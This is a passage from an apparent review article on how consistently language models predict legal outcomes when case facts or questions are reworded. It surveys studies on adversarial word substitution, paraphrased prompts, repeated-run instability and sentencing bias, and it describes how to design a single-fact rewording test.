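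Many of the attacked texts may also have changed in meaning. Raj and Devi accepted any version whose encoding was more than 0.5 similar to the original's. Baral's edited statutes scored 0.982 on one such measure even though most of the edits changed the law, so a cut-off of 0.5 probably rejects very little. In an example from an Indian case, "failed to tell" became "faulted to tell", which is ungrammatical.

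Back-translation helped much less than adversarial training, which suggests that training on ordinary rewordings gives little protection against a deliberate search for wording that changes the prediction. The study does not show whether adversarial training also reduces flips under ordinary rewording, which is more relevant to a paraphrase test. A tester could find out by running the single-fact test before and after adversarial training. It is also unclear whether Raj and Devi generated new attacks against the retrained models for the final test. If they reused the old ones, the table overstates the protection.

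A tester could restrict the search to one fact, have lawyers check each rewording that changes the prediction, and report the result as a worst case, separately from the flip rate for ordinary paraphrases.

### Word substitution in law exams

In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) altered questions from English and German law exams by using a BERT model to replace each word piece with a probability of 15%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered up to 500 multiple-choice and 400 open questions in each language. Both Gemini models did worse on the altered questions, especially the open ones.

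The attack is supposed to replace words with others of similar meaning, but a model like BERT generates words that fit the context. In "The court allowed the appeal", "dismissed" fits as well as "allowed" but reverses the meaning. Some of the lost marks may therefore come from questions whose right answer had changed.

A second attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash supports this suspicion. Ioannou and colleagues inserted random characters into the questions, with a 30% chance at each position. A reader can often still recover the words from such text. The damage had little effect in English, where multiple-choice accuracy did not change and the average score on open questions fell by only 0.12 on a five-point scale. In German, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points and the open-question score by 0.43 points.

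Even with perfect synonyms, the study would provide little evidence about whether individual answers change, because it compares average scores rather than pairs of answers. It also altered the whole question, so the drop in scores could have come from changes to the facts, the legal issue or the answer options.

### Rewording the whole scenario or only the question

Some American judges have asked language models how an ordinary person would understand a disputed word in a contract or law, such as whether "landscaping" covers installing an in-ground trampoline. Two studies tested how much the answers depend on the wording of the prompt.

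*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Jonathan Choi, *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios, including the question and the disputed term. He then compared the probabilities that language models gave to the two possible answers, and found considerable sensitivity to wording across models and training methods.

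Choi used 2,000 versions of each scenario, enough to measure precisely how much the answers to it varied. But the 10,000 texts came from only five scenarios, too few to estimate how common the problem is. A paraphrase could also change every part of the text, so a changed answer can't be traced to a particular part.

Purushothama and colleagues instead used 138 insurance scenarios and only nine versions of the question. They wrote the versions themselves to keep the literal content as constant as possible, because Choi's machine paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially. The scenario stayed the same, while the question might ask whether the policyholder "is covered" or "is not covered", or whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement to that effect. Two versions offered options A and B in opposite orders.

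The study covered 15 models and 138 scenarios, for a total of 2,070 combinations. All nine versions of a scenario led to the same conclusion about coverage in only nine of these combinations. GPT-4 was among the most consistent models, reaching the same conclusion on at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 scenarios.

Much of this inconsistency comes from negation. When the question was "do you disagree with the statement", the model's answer was in the minority of its nine answers in 61% of combinations. Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", which is much closer to a harmless rewording, had this result in 13%.

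A model with a fixed habit of answering can also look extremely inconsistent in this test. If it always answers "yes" or "A", its answers mean that the policyholder is covered in five versions and not covered in the other four. One small Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. If it was repeating "yes" and "A", it would pass a single-fact test perfectly, because rewording a fact could not change its answer. The two tests can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders.

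Most of these models had little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the question, although its answers still did not match people's judgments well. The older results may therefore not apply to newer models, but the follow-up also tested changes to the question, not to the facts of the case.

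### No change at all

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked each model which side should win a case, sending the identical text 20 times. The cases were 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed.

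A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. With the temperature at zero, Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. On a smaller set of 50 questions, o1 was unstable on 14, but its temperature was fixed at 1, so some variation was to be expected.

These percentages count a question as unstable even if only one of 20 answers differs, so they are not flip rates. Two answers picked at random from a 19-to-1 split disagree only 10% of the time, compared with 44% for a 14-to-6 split. The questions were also unusually hard, since the judges had disagreed on them, and a model should give more consistent answers on easier cases.

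The study nevertheless shows why testing a language model requires a baseline from repeated runs on the same unchanged cases. If the answers to a question split 14 to 6 across those runs, many apparent flips after a rewording would not be caused by the rewording.

The baseline also has to come from the model being tested, because a case that is unstable for one model may be stable for another. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three main models, and the correlations between the models' stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18.

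A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers in each pair differed in how much weight they gave the arguments. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor way to decide which of two conflicting predictions to trust.

### Changing a detail about a person

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested whether details that should not affect sentencing do. They started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and varied 65 attributes, including the defendant's sex, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The attributes have 161 values in total, which gives 177,100 versions of the case facts. To make each version, the researchers replaced the sentence that mentioned the attribute. They excluded crimes for which the attribute could matter legally, such as bribery when the attribute was the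 defendant's occupation.

This study's structure is the closest of these to the single-fact test, because it changes a small part of a real case and compares the outputs for the same case. But the new sentence is deliberately not a paraphrase, since "The defendant is a woman" and "The defendant is a man" describe different people. The answer should stay the same only because the law treats that difference as irrelevant.

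Hu and colleagues define inconsistency as the share of judgments for which the output changes when the attribute changes. They measure bias by regressing the logarithm of the prison sentence in months on the attribute, with a separate constant for each judgment. When each case has two versions, this gives the same estimate as averaging the signed differences in log sentence between them. A model can be inconsistent without being biased if its changes go in both directions.

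The study found inconsistency and bias across the 16 language models it tested, and more inconsistent models tended to be less biased. The inconsistency does not show how often rewording flips a prediction, because a predicted sentence length can change by a small amount, while a yes-or-no prediction changes only when it crosses the threshold. Some changes may also come from the model's randomness or from the edit itself.

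### Running the single-fact test on a language model

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse recent freedom-of-expression cases from the Court. This is the only one of these studies to use a 2026 model, but it gives no flip rate because it did not reword any facts. It still helps in designing a test for models that do not reveal their attention weights.

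A language model may have memorised the result of a published judgment during training, and its prediction could then stay the same however the facts are reworded. In early experiments, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised cases, especially well-known ones, so they used cases published from April 2025 onwards. GPT-5.4's training data ran to the end of August 2025, however, and could still include some of them. The safest choice is cases published after the model's training data ends. Changing the names in both versions of a case, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did, may also help.

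A tester can choose which fact to reword by asking the model to cite the numbered paragraphs it relied on. GPT-5.4 cited about 21 per case, compared with about 13 in the Court's own assessment, and never invented a paragraph number. It found 81% to 86% of the paragraphs that the Court had cited from the facts. But 21 paragraphs is a long list to choose from, and because the model's internal reasoning is hidden, the cited paragraphs may not be the ones that produced the prediction.

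A tester can delete each cited fact in turn to find the one with the largest effect, then test paraphrases of that fact. This second test needs new runs of both the original case and the paraphrased versions. If the earlier runs of the original were reused, an unusual set of answers could both make the fact look influential and inflate the measured gap between the original and the paraphrases. A random fact of similar length from the same case serves as the control.

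The instructions, the question and the order of the facts must be identical in both versions of the prompt. If a model is strongly biased toward "yes", its output may stay far from the threshold whatever the facts are, which hides its sensitivity to wording. Running the whole comparison once with "yes or no" and once with "no or yes" can reveal this bias.

Some models give the probability of each possible next word. Purushothama and colleagues ended their question with "Final answer is:" so that the next word would usually be the answer. They then added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", and did the same for "no". If the sums are 0.48 for yes and 0.32 for no, with 0.20 spread over other words, the probability of a violation is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60, and the log-odds are ln(0.48/0.32), or about 0.41. The tester can compare these values before and after the rewording, as with the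 2023 classifier. If most of the probability is on other words, the prompt needs fixing before the comparison.

Using the probability of the final word works poorly for a model that reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning has usually reached a conclusion by then, so the probability will be close to 0 or 1 and will not show how often a new run would reach the other conclusion. The tester has to repeat the whole run and count the answers.

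Running each version of a case twice is enough to estimate average agreement between wordings and between repeats across many cases. With 500 cases and three versions of each (the original, one with the candidate fact reworded and one with the control reworded), this takes 3,000 runs. The tester needs far more runs of a particular case to say that it is sensitive to the rewording.

Unlike the 2023 classifier, a language model processes the facts together, so rewording paragraph 10 can change how it processes paragraph 16. The test can still show that the wording of paragraph 10 affected the prediction, but not whether the effect was direct or came through other paragraphs.
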